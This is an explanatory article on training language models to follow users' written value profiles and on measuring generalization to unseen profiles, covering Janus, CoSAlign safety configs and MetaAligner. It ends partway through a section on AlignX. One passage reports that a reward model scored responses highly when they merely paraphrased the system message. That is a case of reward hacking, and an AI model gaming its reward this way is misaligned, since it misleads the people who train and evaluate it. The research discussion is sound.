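# How language models trained on many value profiles handle new ones

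## What does it mean to follow a value description the model has never seen?

Language models such as those behind chat assistants give, by default, much the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. That suits arithmetic. It suits advice about work, family or money rather less, since people who agree on all the facts may still weigh them differently. One remedy is to hand the model a short written account of what the user cares about. Such an account is a *value profile*: a natural-language statement of what a user values or wants from answers, which the model receives before the request. Each value or requirement in it is a *clause*. An invented profile with three clauses, for a user called Ana, might run:

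> I like to make my own decisions, so give me options rather than instructions. My family's security matters more to me than money or status. Keep answers short.

Suppose Ana asks whether to accept a job abroad at twice her salary. An answer that fits her profile briefly sets out two or three options, starts with how the move would affect her partner's work and her children's schooling, and leaves the choice to her. A better answer for Ben, whose profile puts achievement first and asks for a firm recommendation, would be "Take it" with an argument about his career. Both answers can be accurate and well written.

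*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write each person's profile from their past ratings of things like opinion statements and toxic comments. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) turns each person's results on a 57-item psychological questionnaire into a summary that gives each of 19 values a priority label, from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority". Developers often put the profile in the *system message*, the part of a model's input that sets standing instructions.

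### How a model learns from profiles

Fine-tuning can push a model toward one set of values. The literature review in *Model vs. User* (2026) notes that this fixes the profile at training time and leaves little room for other people's values. A *profile-trained model* learns from many profiles, each paired with responses that suit it. The profile is part of the input, so it can change from one user to the next.

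*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability it assigns to them. Here, the input is a profile followed by a request, and the target is a response that fits both. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, built data of this kind for their Janus model. For every request, they had GPT-4-Turbo write three system messages expressing different values, and then a response to suit each. A model that ignored the system message could not predict which of the three responses was the target.

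*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works from comparisons. A data point, in the standard form that *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) sets out, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. With profiles, the prompt is a profile p plus a request x, and training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|p,x)/π₀(y⁺|p,x) − log π(y⁻|p,x)/π₀(y⁻|p,x) ] )

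Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the copy. Training should make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Whether a model learns to use the profile depends a good deal on where the rejected response, y⁻, comes from. Lee and colleagues took it from the responses to other system messages for the same request, so under Ana's profile the rejected answer would be Ben's, and its only fault is that it suits someone else. The training recipe in *PsyAgent* (2026), a project on personality profiles, instead uses degraded variants of the fitting response. If the degradation makes the text worse in general, a model can learn the preference without using the profile. *What Matters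 in Data for DPO?* (2025) traces DPO performance in general mainly to the quality of the preferred responses and much less to that of the rejected ones. The rejected response probably matters more in profile training, because it can make the profile the only clue to the right choice.

A *reward model* learns from the same kind of pairs. It takes a profile, a request and a response, and outputs a score. When the input includes Ana's profile, training pushes the score for Ana's answer above the score for Ben's. Developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among drafts. Lee and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 64 drafts.

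### 1.16 billion profiles

No training set can contain every profile. The 19 values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include self-direction, security, achievement and tradition. If a profile only marks each value as high, medium or low, there are 3^19 = 1,162,261,467 possible profiles. Lee and colleagues wrote about 197,000 system messages. Even if each message matched a different profile, together they would cover only about one in 5,900.

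The figure of a billion combinations is too high in one respect, because many of them must be rare in real people. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle where neighbours share a motivation and opposites conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted combinations that occur, so they took their profiles from a separate survey of 959 Americans instead of making up synthetic ones. In other respects the figure is far too low, since it leaves out wording, length, preferences about style (Ana's third clause doesn't fit any of the 19 values), and everything people care about that Schwartz did not list.

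### Five ways for a profile to be new

So a model in use will constantly receive profiles that were absent from its training. "Absent" can mean different things, and Ana's profile can illustrate all of them.

The mildest case is *a new request under a known profile*, as when a user whose profile was in the training data asks how to invest a small inheritance. A model could handle this by learning what answers under that profile look like. Test sets sometimes measure only this without making it obvious. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined a news-categorization task from the personalization benchmark LaMP, which supplies each user's past articles in place of stated values. All 323 users in its validation set also appear in the full training file, because the benchmark splits the data by time and not by person.

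A description can also have *a new wording*. Ana might write: "Lay out the choices and leave the choosing to me. Pay and rank come a long way after keeping my family safe. Be brief." Her values haven't changed, but a model that had learned to rely on the phrase "options and not instructions" would no longer find it. New wording deserves its own category because Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that rewording a persona prompt disturbed patterns that often held when the examples or the country changed.

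*A new combination* consists of familiar traits. Suppose the training profiles with the "options" clause all belonged to people who put achievement first, while everyone who put family security first wanted a firm recommendation. The training data would then include each of Ana's traits, but never together. Researchers call a test designed this way a compositional split. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran an experiment that comes close to one. They trained a separate small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each Schwartz value, then combined add-ons to serve 152 survey respondents whose profiles were not used in training.

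When a profile includes *a new value*, familiar parts are no longer enough. Suppose Ana adds, "I want to keep up the customs I grew up with", and no training profile mentions tradition in any form. The model has no training examples of how to serve that clause, so it has to draw on whatever it learned about tradition before profile training began. This is an out-of-distribution value. It is hard to confirm that a value is new in this sense, because training data can cover so many values. The data of Lee and colleagues contain 797,904 distinct value descriptions, and it is difficult to think of a value that none of them touches on.

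*Clauses that conflict* can also make a profile new, because the model has to trade one against another even if each is familiar. Ana might add "Show me every consideration you weighed" to a profile that already asks for short answers. Often the conflict appears only when a request brings it out. If she asks whether to put the family's savings into a business of her own, her independence favors investing, but her family's security favors keeping the savings. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a tension between values in 25% of those that sought personal advice.

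Real tests tend to mix several of these kinds of novelty. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on profiles of half their raters and tested it on the other half. A held-out rater's profile has new wording, probably a new combination of values, and perhaps a new value. Success is good evidence that something the model learned carries over to new people, but it would be hard to tell which kind of novelty caused a failure.

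### The gap, and the share of the gain that transfers

Most of this research scores responses with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's responses. The judge prompt in *CoPA* (2026), a benchmark for personalized question answering, is typical. It contains the user profile, the question and the response, and the judge gives 0 if the response violates a preference or ignores a high-priority requirement, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full one. Lee and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead had their judge rate how strongly a response expresses each of the 19 values, then correlated those ratings with the user's own ranking.

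Such judges are noisy. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) tested 18 prompted models on pairs of responses from a Chinese assistant's logs, where the real user's choice was known. Without a profile, the models picked the user's choice 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% for human annotators. Adding the profile, which lists behaviour and demographics but no values, improved 17 of the 18 models. For value ratings, Poole and Jahanbakhsh report a correlation of 0.48 between their judge and human raters. Small differences in judge scores therefore need large samples to support them.

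The *generalization gap* is performance on seen profiles minus performance on comparable unseen ones:

gap = trained score on seen profiles − trained score on unseen profiles

Take an invented case on a scale from 1 to 5. Before profile training a model scores 3.9 on both sets. Afterwards it scores 4.4 on the seen profiles and 4.1 on the unseen ones. The gap is 0.3. By itself that number does not tell anyone how much the training was worth to a new user, so a companion measure helps:

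share transferred = (gain on unseen profiles) ÷ (gain on seen profiles)

Here the gains are 0.2 on unseen profiles and 0.5 on seen ones, so 40% of the benefit transfers to unseen profiles. The same gap between the two sets can occur with different transfer shares. If the untrained model had scored 3.0 on both sets, the gap would still be 0.3, but the share would be 1.1/1.4, or 79%. If the unseen profiles had been harder from the start, with an untrained score of 3.7 against 3.9 for the seen ones, 0.2 of the gap would have existed before any training, and the share would be 0.4/0.5, or 80%. This is why the untrained model's score on both sets matters, and why the definition includes "comparable".

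When the gain is small, a small scoring error can change the share a lot. In the original example, an error of 0.1 in the trained model's unseen score could put the share anywhere between 20% and 60%.

Romanova and colleagues split their 323 users into two halves and trained small modules around a frozen Qwen2.5-3B on one half at a time. Accuracy averaged 78.4% for users in the training half and 73.8% for the others, a gap of 4.6 points. They did not train a separate model without user histories on these halves, so we don't know what share of the gain from histories transferred to users outside the training half.

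### Whose profile did the answer follow?

A model can do well on either measure without following the profile. A clear, accurate, considerate answer to Ana's question will please most judges under most profiles, and fine-tuning on responses from a stronger model can improve answers generally. Lee and colleagues found that Janus's score fell only slightly when they removed the system messages at test time, even though the judge was still grading for fit to the missing profile.

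The *swapped-profile check* separates how well a response follows a profile from how good it is in general. A grader scores each response against the profile it was written for and against another user's profile, then subtracts the second score from the first. General quality raises both scores, so it cancels out. A related version keeps the same grading but gives the model the wrong profile as input.

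Hong and colleagues give an example of the first version. They compared responses written with and without the user's profile. An evaluator without the profile preferred the profile-free response 62.5% of the time. Giving the evaluator the true profile lowered this to 54.8%. With a scrambled profile, 57% of this drop disappeared, which implies that the remaining 43% came from the mere presence of profile text.

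Results for the second version vary widely. In *Less Is Personal* (2026), Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that replacing a user's entire history with someone else's lowered an overall quality index on six LaMP tasks only from 100 to 98.0. *PsyAgent* reports a far larger drop, from 72.18 to 55.73, when the replacement profile was of equal length and chosen to mismatch the target personality. The amount of information about the user also matters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicts individual evaluators' judgments from examples of their earlier ones. A person's own examples had a negligible advantage over other people's when only one was given, but the advantage grew with the number of examples.

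How well a model appears to handle unseen users can depend heavily on whose histories are compared with their own. Romanova and colleagues point out that a random stranger's history differs in topic as well as in taste, so a drop in accuracy may only reflect irrelevant material. In their test, users' own histories beat random strangers' by 11.0 points for seen users and 7.9 for unseen ones, which looks like healthy transfer of about 72%. Against the histories of *similar* users, the advantage was 3.2 points for seen users and 0.65 for unseen ones, or about 20%. The interval around the 0.65 runs from −1.1 to 2.2, so the advantage for unseen users may be zero.

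Value profiles contain less topic-specific content than histories made of news articles, but topic can still affect the scores. Ben's profile never mentions family, so any answer containing the word may score better under Ana's. A harder and fairer swap would keep Ana's profile but reverse one clause, so that money and status outrank the family's security. Zhou and colleagues do this with persona prompts. They compare two prompts that differ in exactly one attribute and measure how much the model's preference between two fixed answers changes.

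The check also needs requests whose answers should depend on the profile. If Ana and Ben both ask for the boiling point of water, the answers they get should be about the same.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the trained model's answers for seen profiles score 4.4 under their own profile and 3.8 under a swapped one, while those for unseen profiles score 4.1 and 3.9. The overall score is 0.3 lower for unseen profiles, and the part that depends on the profile, which is the gap between the two scores, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the unseen answers had scored 4.1 under both profiles, the 40% transfer computed earlier would have come entirely from better general answers.

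## What did training on 197,000 system messages achieve?

Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues released in May 2024, was the first attempt to train one model on so many written profiles that it would follow new ones. In early experiments, they had noticed that open models adapted poorly to unfamiliar system messages, while proprietary models did not have this problem. They suspected the training data was the cause, because developers had fine-tuned most open models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", which gave the models no chance to learn how to adapt to different messages.

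The remedy is modeled on instruction tuning, in which training on many different tasks enables a model to carry out tasks it wasn't trained on. Training on many different system messages might similarly enable a model to follow preferences it wasn't trained on.

### How GPT-4-Turbo wrote the data

To build the training set, Multifaceted Collection, Lee and colleagues pooled 1.27 million requests from five public datasets, removed duplicates and sampled 100,000. They then dropped requests with phrases like "you are" or "imagine", which often introduce a role or style that would compete with the system message. This left 65,653 requests, many of them about programming and mathematics. The largest source, a collection of coding questions, supplied 14,779.

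Next they wrote 107 seed values by hand, in four dimensions and 18 subdimensions:

| Dimension | Subdimensions | Seed values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 6 | 66 | formal, step-by-step, cheerful |
| Background knowledge | 5 | 5 | novice, expert |
| Informativeness | 4 | 18 | practical, original, nuanced insights |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 18 | no minor errors, express uncertainty, culturally inclusive |

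For each request, GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, wrote four preferences, one per dimension, using a randomly chosen set of seeds as a guide. It turned these preferences into a system message of about a paragraph that gives the responding model a suitable role. It then wrote the response Janus should learn to give to the request under that message. Running this procedure three times per request produced 196,956 system messages, each with its own response.

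One request in the data is for a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. The preferences paired with it are for code the user can apply immediately, an answer suited to a reader with basic programming knowledge, several ways of solving the problem, and attention to the ethics of code. The resulting system message gives the model the role of an "adept Python mentor", and the response contains a one-line function and then a more informative version.

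The fixed dimensions had a practical purpose. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo invent preferences freely, the ten samples they inspected were more specific to the topic but often irrelevant to the task. For a maths problem that happened to involve apples, the model wrote a preference about nutrition. Other preferences gave away part of the solution.

The data contains 797,904 distinct value descriptions, about four for every system message. Each message combines four descriptions, so almost none occurs twice, and the figure mostly counts different strings. For example, "Use clear, direct language without superfluous detail" and "Provide a straightforward and brief explanation" count as two values.

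### Mostly qualities of a response

Of the 107 seeds, 45 are tones, such as "polite", "funny" or "anxiety". Only two, "moral and ethical" and "culturally inclusive", come under morality. Even "liberalism" is listed as a tone, among personality traits and next to "intellectual openness". On their project page, Lee and colleagues define a preference as a description of "a quality that a desirable response should possess". The data fit that definition well, but it is narrower than Schwartz's concept of values. Ana's request for short answers would fit in Multifaceted Collection, but no seed corresponds to her statement that her family's security matters more than money or status.

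While writing the descriptions, GPT-4-Turbo expanded the number of subdimensions from 18 to 6,027. Some of its descriptions have moral content, such as "Promotes non-violence" and "Respectful consideration of wildlife", but few users would want the opposite, so a model rarely has to give one user an answer that another would reject on moral grounds. In one test item, the user plans to shut down an all-girls club at school and asks whether that would be bad. The system message calls for empathy, a gentle tone and attention to the effects on the community, but it doesn't include the user's views on single-sex clubs, which a statement of the user's values might have included.

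Each message is also paired with a single request, whereas Ana's profile has to work for anything she asks. A message can therefore be more helpful than a standing profile could be. Another test item asks whether sunlight filling a room caused the opening of the curtains or the reverse. One of its system messages contains the answer, because it describes a physics tutor who connects everyday actions to their outcomes and gives "the simple act of opening curtains" and "a room bathed in sunlight" as the example. Lee and colleagues point out that other messages are more general, and that the one about the Python mentor would suit any coding problem.

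The curtains item does show Janus adapting to the system message. When the message called for plain logic, Janus reasoned through the order of events. With the physics tutor's message, it gave a longer explanation of photons and how materials absorb or reflect light.

One experiment came closer to values in the political sense, but it didn't use profiles. Lee and colleagues compared the models' answers to opinion surveys and a personality inventory with those of people in the United States and Japan. Fine-tuning had moved Janus's answers away from the human distribution about half as far as it had moved those of Mistral 7B Instruct. The experiment measured the opinions a model expresses by default, so it doesn't show whether a written profile could change them.

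### The test on 921 new messages

Lee and colleagues trained Janus by supervised fine-tuning of the open model Mistral 7B v0.2. To test it, they built Multifaceted Bench from 315 requests in five existing benchmarks. For each request, GPT-4-Turbo wrote three new system messages, each with a reference answer and four scoring rubrics, one per dimension. Human annotators checked the resulting 945 items, and 24 were removed, leaving 921.

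In the human evaluation, English-speaking Korean undergraduates compared Janus's responses with those of three other models. They saw the request, the system message, the rubric and the reference answer. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The win rates count a tie in Janus's favour only if both responses were good, so equal models would not score 50%. If two equal models tied in a fifth of comparisons, each would have a tie-or-win rate of 60%. The paper's introduction gives win rates of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, with GPT-4-Turbo as the third opponent. These are lower than the rates in the final abstract by Lee and colleagues. With 315 comparisons per opponent, the sampling error is about 5 points either way. Nine raters with 105 comparisons each account for exactly the 945 comparisons,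 so apparently only one person judged each pair, and agreement between raters can't be measured.

For the automatic evaluation, GPT-4-Turbo graded each response from 1 to 5 on all four rubrics. Lee and colleagues averaged the grades over the rubrics and over three rounds of judging:

| Model | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (base model, no assistant training) | 2.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |
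| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus 7B | 4.17 |
| Janus 7B with DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

The increase from 2.23 to 4.17 mostly reflects the difference between a raw text predictor and an assistant. Janus scores 0.24 higher than Mistral's own assistant version, which shares the same base, and 0.07 higher than Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general assistant of similar size from Meta. The DPO version of Janus, which started from a model trained on only one message per request, improved from 4.24 to 4.31 when the reward model picked the best of 64 drafts. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger than Janus and was not trained on the Collection, beat every version of Janus, including this one.

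Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, so Janus's ranking is weak evidence of what profile training would add today. Comparisons between versions of Janus are more useful because they hold the base model and the requests constant.

### Where the gain came from

Lee and colleagues trained four versions of Janus on the same requests, with all responses written by GPT-4-Turbo. Two versions learned from generally helpful responses, written under default system messages like "You are a helpful assistant". The other two learned from the profile-specific responses in the Collection. The last column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability that includes no profiles.

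| System message in training | Responses in training | Multifaceted Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Profile-specific | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Profile | Profile-specific | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The score on Multifaceted Bench rose from 3.88 to 4.17, a gain of 0.29. Nearly half of that gain, 0.13, came from profile-specific responses alone. The model trained on these responses without the system messages was given three different answers to each request, with no information about why they differed. It therefore could not have learned to match an answer to a profile, but it could have learned traits that such answers share, such as being long, detailed and considerate of the reader.

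Adding the system messages produced the other 0.16. This is the paper's best evidence that profile training itself helps, and Lee and colleagues conclude from it that a model has trouble learning to personalize unless the preferences are explicit in its input. But some of the 0.16 probably has other causes. The same change raised the score on MT-Bench, which involves no profiles, from 7.61 to 7.74. A model trained without system messages may also do worse at test time because a paragraph before the request is unfamiliar. To separate these effects, one could train another model with each response paired with the wrong system message. That model would be used to long messages but would have learned nothing from their content.

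The 0.16 is also slightly smaller than the gap between two scores the paper gives for GPT-4, which are 4.27 beside the ablation results and 4.10 in the main results. Mistral Instruct and Janus have the same scores in both places, so the gap may be an error in one number rather than a sign of noise. Lee and colleagues don't report how much scores vary by chance across repeated training runs.

A second relevant experiment removed the system messages at test time. Scores dropped only slightly for Janus and GPT-4-Turbo, but a good deal more for Mistral 7B Instruct and the Mistral base model. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness, since Janus gives good responses with or without a system message. This is useful to developers because many users will never write a profile. But if Janus can do almost as well without the profile, most of its score must come from something other than following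 it.

The complete test item in the code repository for *Janus* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a response can suit a profile that the model never received. The user took a dog for a walk and later realized that this was a bad idea in the rain, and the model has to guess what happened in between. The system message describes an imaginative narrator of stories about pets. The four rubrics cover engaging storytelling, knowledge of how dogs react to rain, insightful reasoning from the known facts, and concern for the animal's well-being. Only the first is hard to guess from the request. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the preferences to fit the request, and Janus was trained on nearly 200,000 examples of the kind of preferences GPT-4-Turbo tends to write, so it may have learned to supply the likely ones by default.

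The two experiments are compatible because training with profiles can make a model better at answering in general, and some of that improvement remains when no profile is given. Neither experiment measures how much Janus's answers depend on *which* profile it receives, and the paper has no swapped-profile check like the one described earlier.

Each model answered each request three times, under a different system message each time. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, the three responses averaged 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4-Turbo, so Janus varied its wording the most. But these models choose their words partly at random, so three responses under the same message would also differ. Without a measure of that difference, it is unclear how much of the variation is due to the messages.

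### How new were the test messages?

Lee and colleagues took several steps to keep the test separate from the training data. They excluded requests that occur in the Collection, had GPT-4-Turbo write new preferences, and checked the overlap in wording with a measure called ROUGE-L. This finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n, then

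ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. It averaged 0.17 between test and training messages, and 0.21 between the preference descriptions for a single training request. Lee and colleagues take the lower score for test messages to confirm that the test represents unseen preferences.

ROUGE-L is a sensible check for copied text, and earlier work on synthetic data used it the same way, but it cannot detect whether a *value* is new. In Ana's profile, "give me options rather than instructions" has six words. The rewording from the first section, "Lay out the choices and leave the choosing to me", has ten. The two express the same wish but share only the word "me", so their ROUGE-L score is 2/16, or 0.125, which is lower than the average in the paper. The opposite wish, "give me instructions rather than options", shares four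 words in order with the original and scores 8/12, or 0.67.

An average can also hide close matches. A test message that exactly matched one of the 196,956 training messages would have almost the same average overlap as one that matched none. Lee and colleagues report a maximum of 0.28, but that is the highest figure among the three messages for a request, and they don't say whether each message's figure comes from its closest match in the training data or from an average.

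Multifaceted Bench thus tests new requests together with new wordings and new combinations of preferences. It probably includes few new values, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the training and test messages by much the same procedure and along the same four dimensions. *SyRuP* (2026), which trains on preference pairs from the Collection, likewise treats Multifaceted Bench as its "main in-domain evaluation benchmark" and uses a separate test of checkable instructions for evidence beyond the training structure.

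The paper also reports no scores for profiles seen in training, so it doesn't show the generalization gap. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether Janus handles new system messages better than other models do, and comparing the models answers that question.

### One model as author and judge

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the training messages and the responses that Janus learned to imitate. It also wrote the test messages, reference answers and rubrics, and graded the results. Janus might therefore score well simply because it was trained to write like GPT-4-Turbo. The imitation is visible in the length of Janus's responses, which closely matches that of the reference answers. On average, Janus's responses are longer than those of Mistral Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo itself.

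Lee and colleagues have a reasonable defence on both points. The human raters also favoured Janus over the three models they compared it with. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness that corrects for length, Janus had a win rate of 26.9%, against 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 17.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The scores in the table above also offer some support, since a judge with a strong bias towards its own writing would not have rated Llama 3 70B slightly higher than GPT-4-Turbo.

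This is only a partial answer. The raters used rubrics and reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo, so their verdicts were not independent of it. AlpacaEval has no profiles, and correcting for length there doesn't correct for it on Multifaceted Bench. Lee and colleagues also found that their reward model at one stage gave high scores to responses that merely paraphrased the system message. They fixed this with more training on general helpfulness data, but they do not say whether the GPT-4-Turbo judge has the same weakness.

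The reference answers are a more serious concern. When annotators checked the 945 original test items, they rated 70% of the references as good. Another 23.7%, or about 224, followed the request but not the system message, and 6.3% were poor. They also found that 22.8% of the rubrics did not meet the criteria for evaluation. Lee and colleagues consider this quality similar to that of other synthetic datasets, and they removed 24 items. Even if all 24 were among the items whose references ignored the system message, about 200 such items would remain, more than a fifth of the final benchmark. The judge's instructions describe the reference as an answer that deserves a 5, so in those cases the judge may mistake a response that ignores the profile for an ideal one.

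The same fault could affect training. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the training responses in a similar way, and if it overlooked the system message as often there, roughly 47,000 of the 197,000 examples would train Janus to do the same. Nobody has measured that rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people could not check the whole Collection, so they had a small Llama model grade 20,000 of its system messages. It gave 68.8% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and specificity, and 85.6% for coherence and naturalness. It did not grade whether the responses follow the messages.

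Later users can avoid some of these problems by changing how responses are judged. *MATO* (2026), which appears to use the same benchmark, has GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each response on one preference at a time. The judges receive the rubric but no reference answer, so errors in a reference can't affect the scores, though errors in the rubric still can.

### What others found with the data and the model

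The Collection has been useful to other researchers because it pairs each request with several system messages. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), developed at the same time as Janus, combined 13,333 samples from the Collection with two other datasets to train a reward model that takes the user's context into account.

Training on other data can also raise scores on Multifaceted Bench. In *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025) used open models to generate system messages, because public datasets often lack them or have restrictive licences. Models trained on the generated data improved on the benchmark. The benchmark must therefore partly measure a skill that differently produced data can teach, not just familiarity with the Collection.

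The clearest outside test of Janus itself is less favourable. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave 14 models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Each question came with a relevant preference, such as a wish for straightforward explanations. For questions a model answered correctly without the preference, they counted how often adding it led to a wrong answer ("breakage") or to an answer that did not follow the preference ("alignment failure").

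Janus had the highest alignment failure rate of all the models, at 16%, an increase of 8% over Mistral 7B Instruct. Most other models were at 10% or below. Janus also had the highest rate of either kind of failure, at 34%, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1, the best model in the test. Okite and colleagues conclude that "naive" fine-tuning on preference data does not make a model robust.

The comparison with Mistral Instruct doesn't fully isolate the effect of Janus's training, because Janus comes from the Mistral base model and never went through Mistral's own assistant training. The test format may also have hurt Janus, which had learned to write long, tailored prose. A model got credit for a correct answer only if it named one of the lettered options, and Okite and colleagues found that models in general did this less often when they had a preference to follow. The preferences were mostly of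 a sort that Janus's training covers, such as clarity, conciseness and practical examples. But the form of the profile and the kind of task were different, and this was enough for Janus to lose its advantage over Mistral Instruct in following preferences.

Okite and colleagues then added irrelevant preferences, about things like travel or shopping, to the relevant one. All the models became worse at following the relevant preference, but only Janus also gave clearly more wrong answers, with a 20% rise in breakage. This may be because GPT-4-Turbo had written every preference in the Collection for the request it came with, so Janus had hardly ever seen a clause that it should ignore. A standing profile has many clauses that are irrelevant to a given request. When Ana asks for help with a spreadsheet, for example, her views on money and family have no bearing on the answer.

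## How large is the gap between seen and unseen profiles?

The generalization gap is unknown for Janus. Other projects have deliberately kept some values out of training, which makes it clearer what "unseen" means, and some of them report scores for both seen and unseen profiles. All of their base models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Values kept out of training

The most complete comparison comes from *Controllable Safety Alignment*, in which Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a *safety config*, a written statement in the system message of which risky kinds of content the model may produce. A game studio's config might allow violence but not hate speech. A config is closer to an organization's policy than to a person's outlook, but the model must use it in much the same way as a person's value profile, because the same request can call for a full answer under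 one config and a refusal under another.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, CoSAlign, begins with about 40,000 prompts, which a GPT-4 classifier labels with eight risk categories. Each prompt then gets four configs that allow different sets of categories, so that some permit its content and others forbid it. Ten handwritten templates turn the 2^8 = 256 possible sets into text, which makes 2,560 possible configs. They trained on 122,000 pairs of responses, first by SFT and then by DPO. The preferred response in each pair contains nothing that the config forbids. The other is worse under that config, for instance because it includes forbidden content or fails to address the request.

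Weapons, drugs and sexual content were held out of training to test unseen configs. These configs therefore contain new values, not just new combinations of known ones. If the three are among the eight listed categories, training covered at most 2^5 = 32 combinations of the other five. The wording of the unseen configs is still familiar, because templates produced both the seen and unseen ones.

The test has 3,200 prompts under eight configs, five seen and three unseen. GPT-4o rates each response's helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and judges whether the response respects the config, with f set to 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average of h × f, so a refusal earns 0. A model that helped with everything would gain points on allowed requests and lose them on forbidden ones, which makes the score more sensitive to the config than a judge's overall grade.

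After training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.408 on seen configs and 0.293 on unseen ones, a gap of 0.115. Most of that gap existed before training, when the model scored 0.182 and 0.091 with the same configs in its system message. Training raised the score by 0.226 on seen configs and 0.202 on unseen ones, so 89% of the gain transferred to unseen configs.

The earlier gap may come from Llama's original safety training, if that made it refuse requests about weapons or drugs more firmly than other requests. It may also come from the mix of prompts. A correct refusal scores zero, so a config that forbids most of what its test prompts ask for has a lower maximum score.

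The share of responses that were helpful and within the rules rose by 28 points for both seen configs (from 23.7% to 52.0%) and unseen ones (from 14.7% to 42.8%). The share that were helpful but broke the rules rose from 2.0% to 5.2% for seen configs and from 2.9% to 8.0% for unseen ones. The model apparently used new permissions about as well as old ones but broke the rules more often with unseen configs. Those violations were not necessarily in the new categories, since Zhang and colleagues found that, across the whole test, the model was less likely to produce held-out categories than others when a config forbade them.

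The gain with Janus is unlikely to come even partly from better answers in general, because the trained model's average on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five longer configs, with 40 prompts each, that specialists in probing models for harmful output wrote by hand. One is for a game studio that allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Human judges gave the CoSAlign model 0.597 on this set. A different version of Llama 3.1 8B, with five worked examples in its prompt, got 0.363. Training on templated configs therefore seems to help with freer, more detailed ones too. These five configs have no seen counterpart, so they can't be used to measure the gap between seen and unseen profiles.

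Transfer was weaker in a test where the preferences were qualities of a response, as they were for Janus. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite other models' answers to serve a list of objectives. The model receives a question, a draft answer and the list, with a short description of each objective. One version learned four objectives: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers then added six new ones to the list, one at a time: "specific", "factual", "readable", "fair", "repeat" and "length".

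GPT-4 compared the edited answers with reference answers from the dataset. For drafts by Llama 2 Chat 70B, the 7-billion-parameter editor won 63.9% of the time on the trained objectives and 48.5% on the new ones. The gap of 15.4 points is approximate because the two figures come from separate runs. Yang and colleagues report that editing improved on the original drafts by an average of 26.6 points for trained objectives and 14.25 for new ones, so about 54% of the improvement carried over. A 13-billion-parameter editor had a win rate of 61.25% on the new objectives.

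Some of that transfer may come from generally better writing. When the editor worked only on instruction following, GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness also went up. But there is some evidence that the new descriptions mattered. An objective's win rate rose sharply when its description was added to the list, and adding "fair" lowered the rates for "readable" and "factual". We wouldn't expect this pattern from an editor that ignored the descriptions.

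### Where the unseen set scored higher

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that covers many kinds of personal preferences and shows how misleading a comparison between two test sets can be. The team built AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples, and trained a model called AlignXpert on it.

Each profile describes a user's preferences along 90 dimensions. Some come from psychology, including the Big Five personality traits and Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Others, such as honesty, come from AI research, and still others come from interest tags on social media sites. A user can want more of a dimension, want less of it or be neutral, which allows 3^90 combinations, or about 9 × 10^42.

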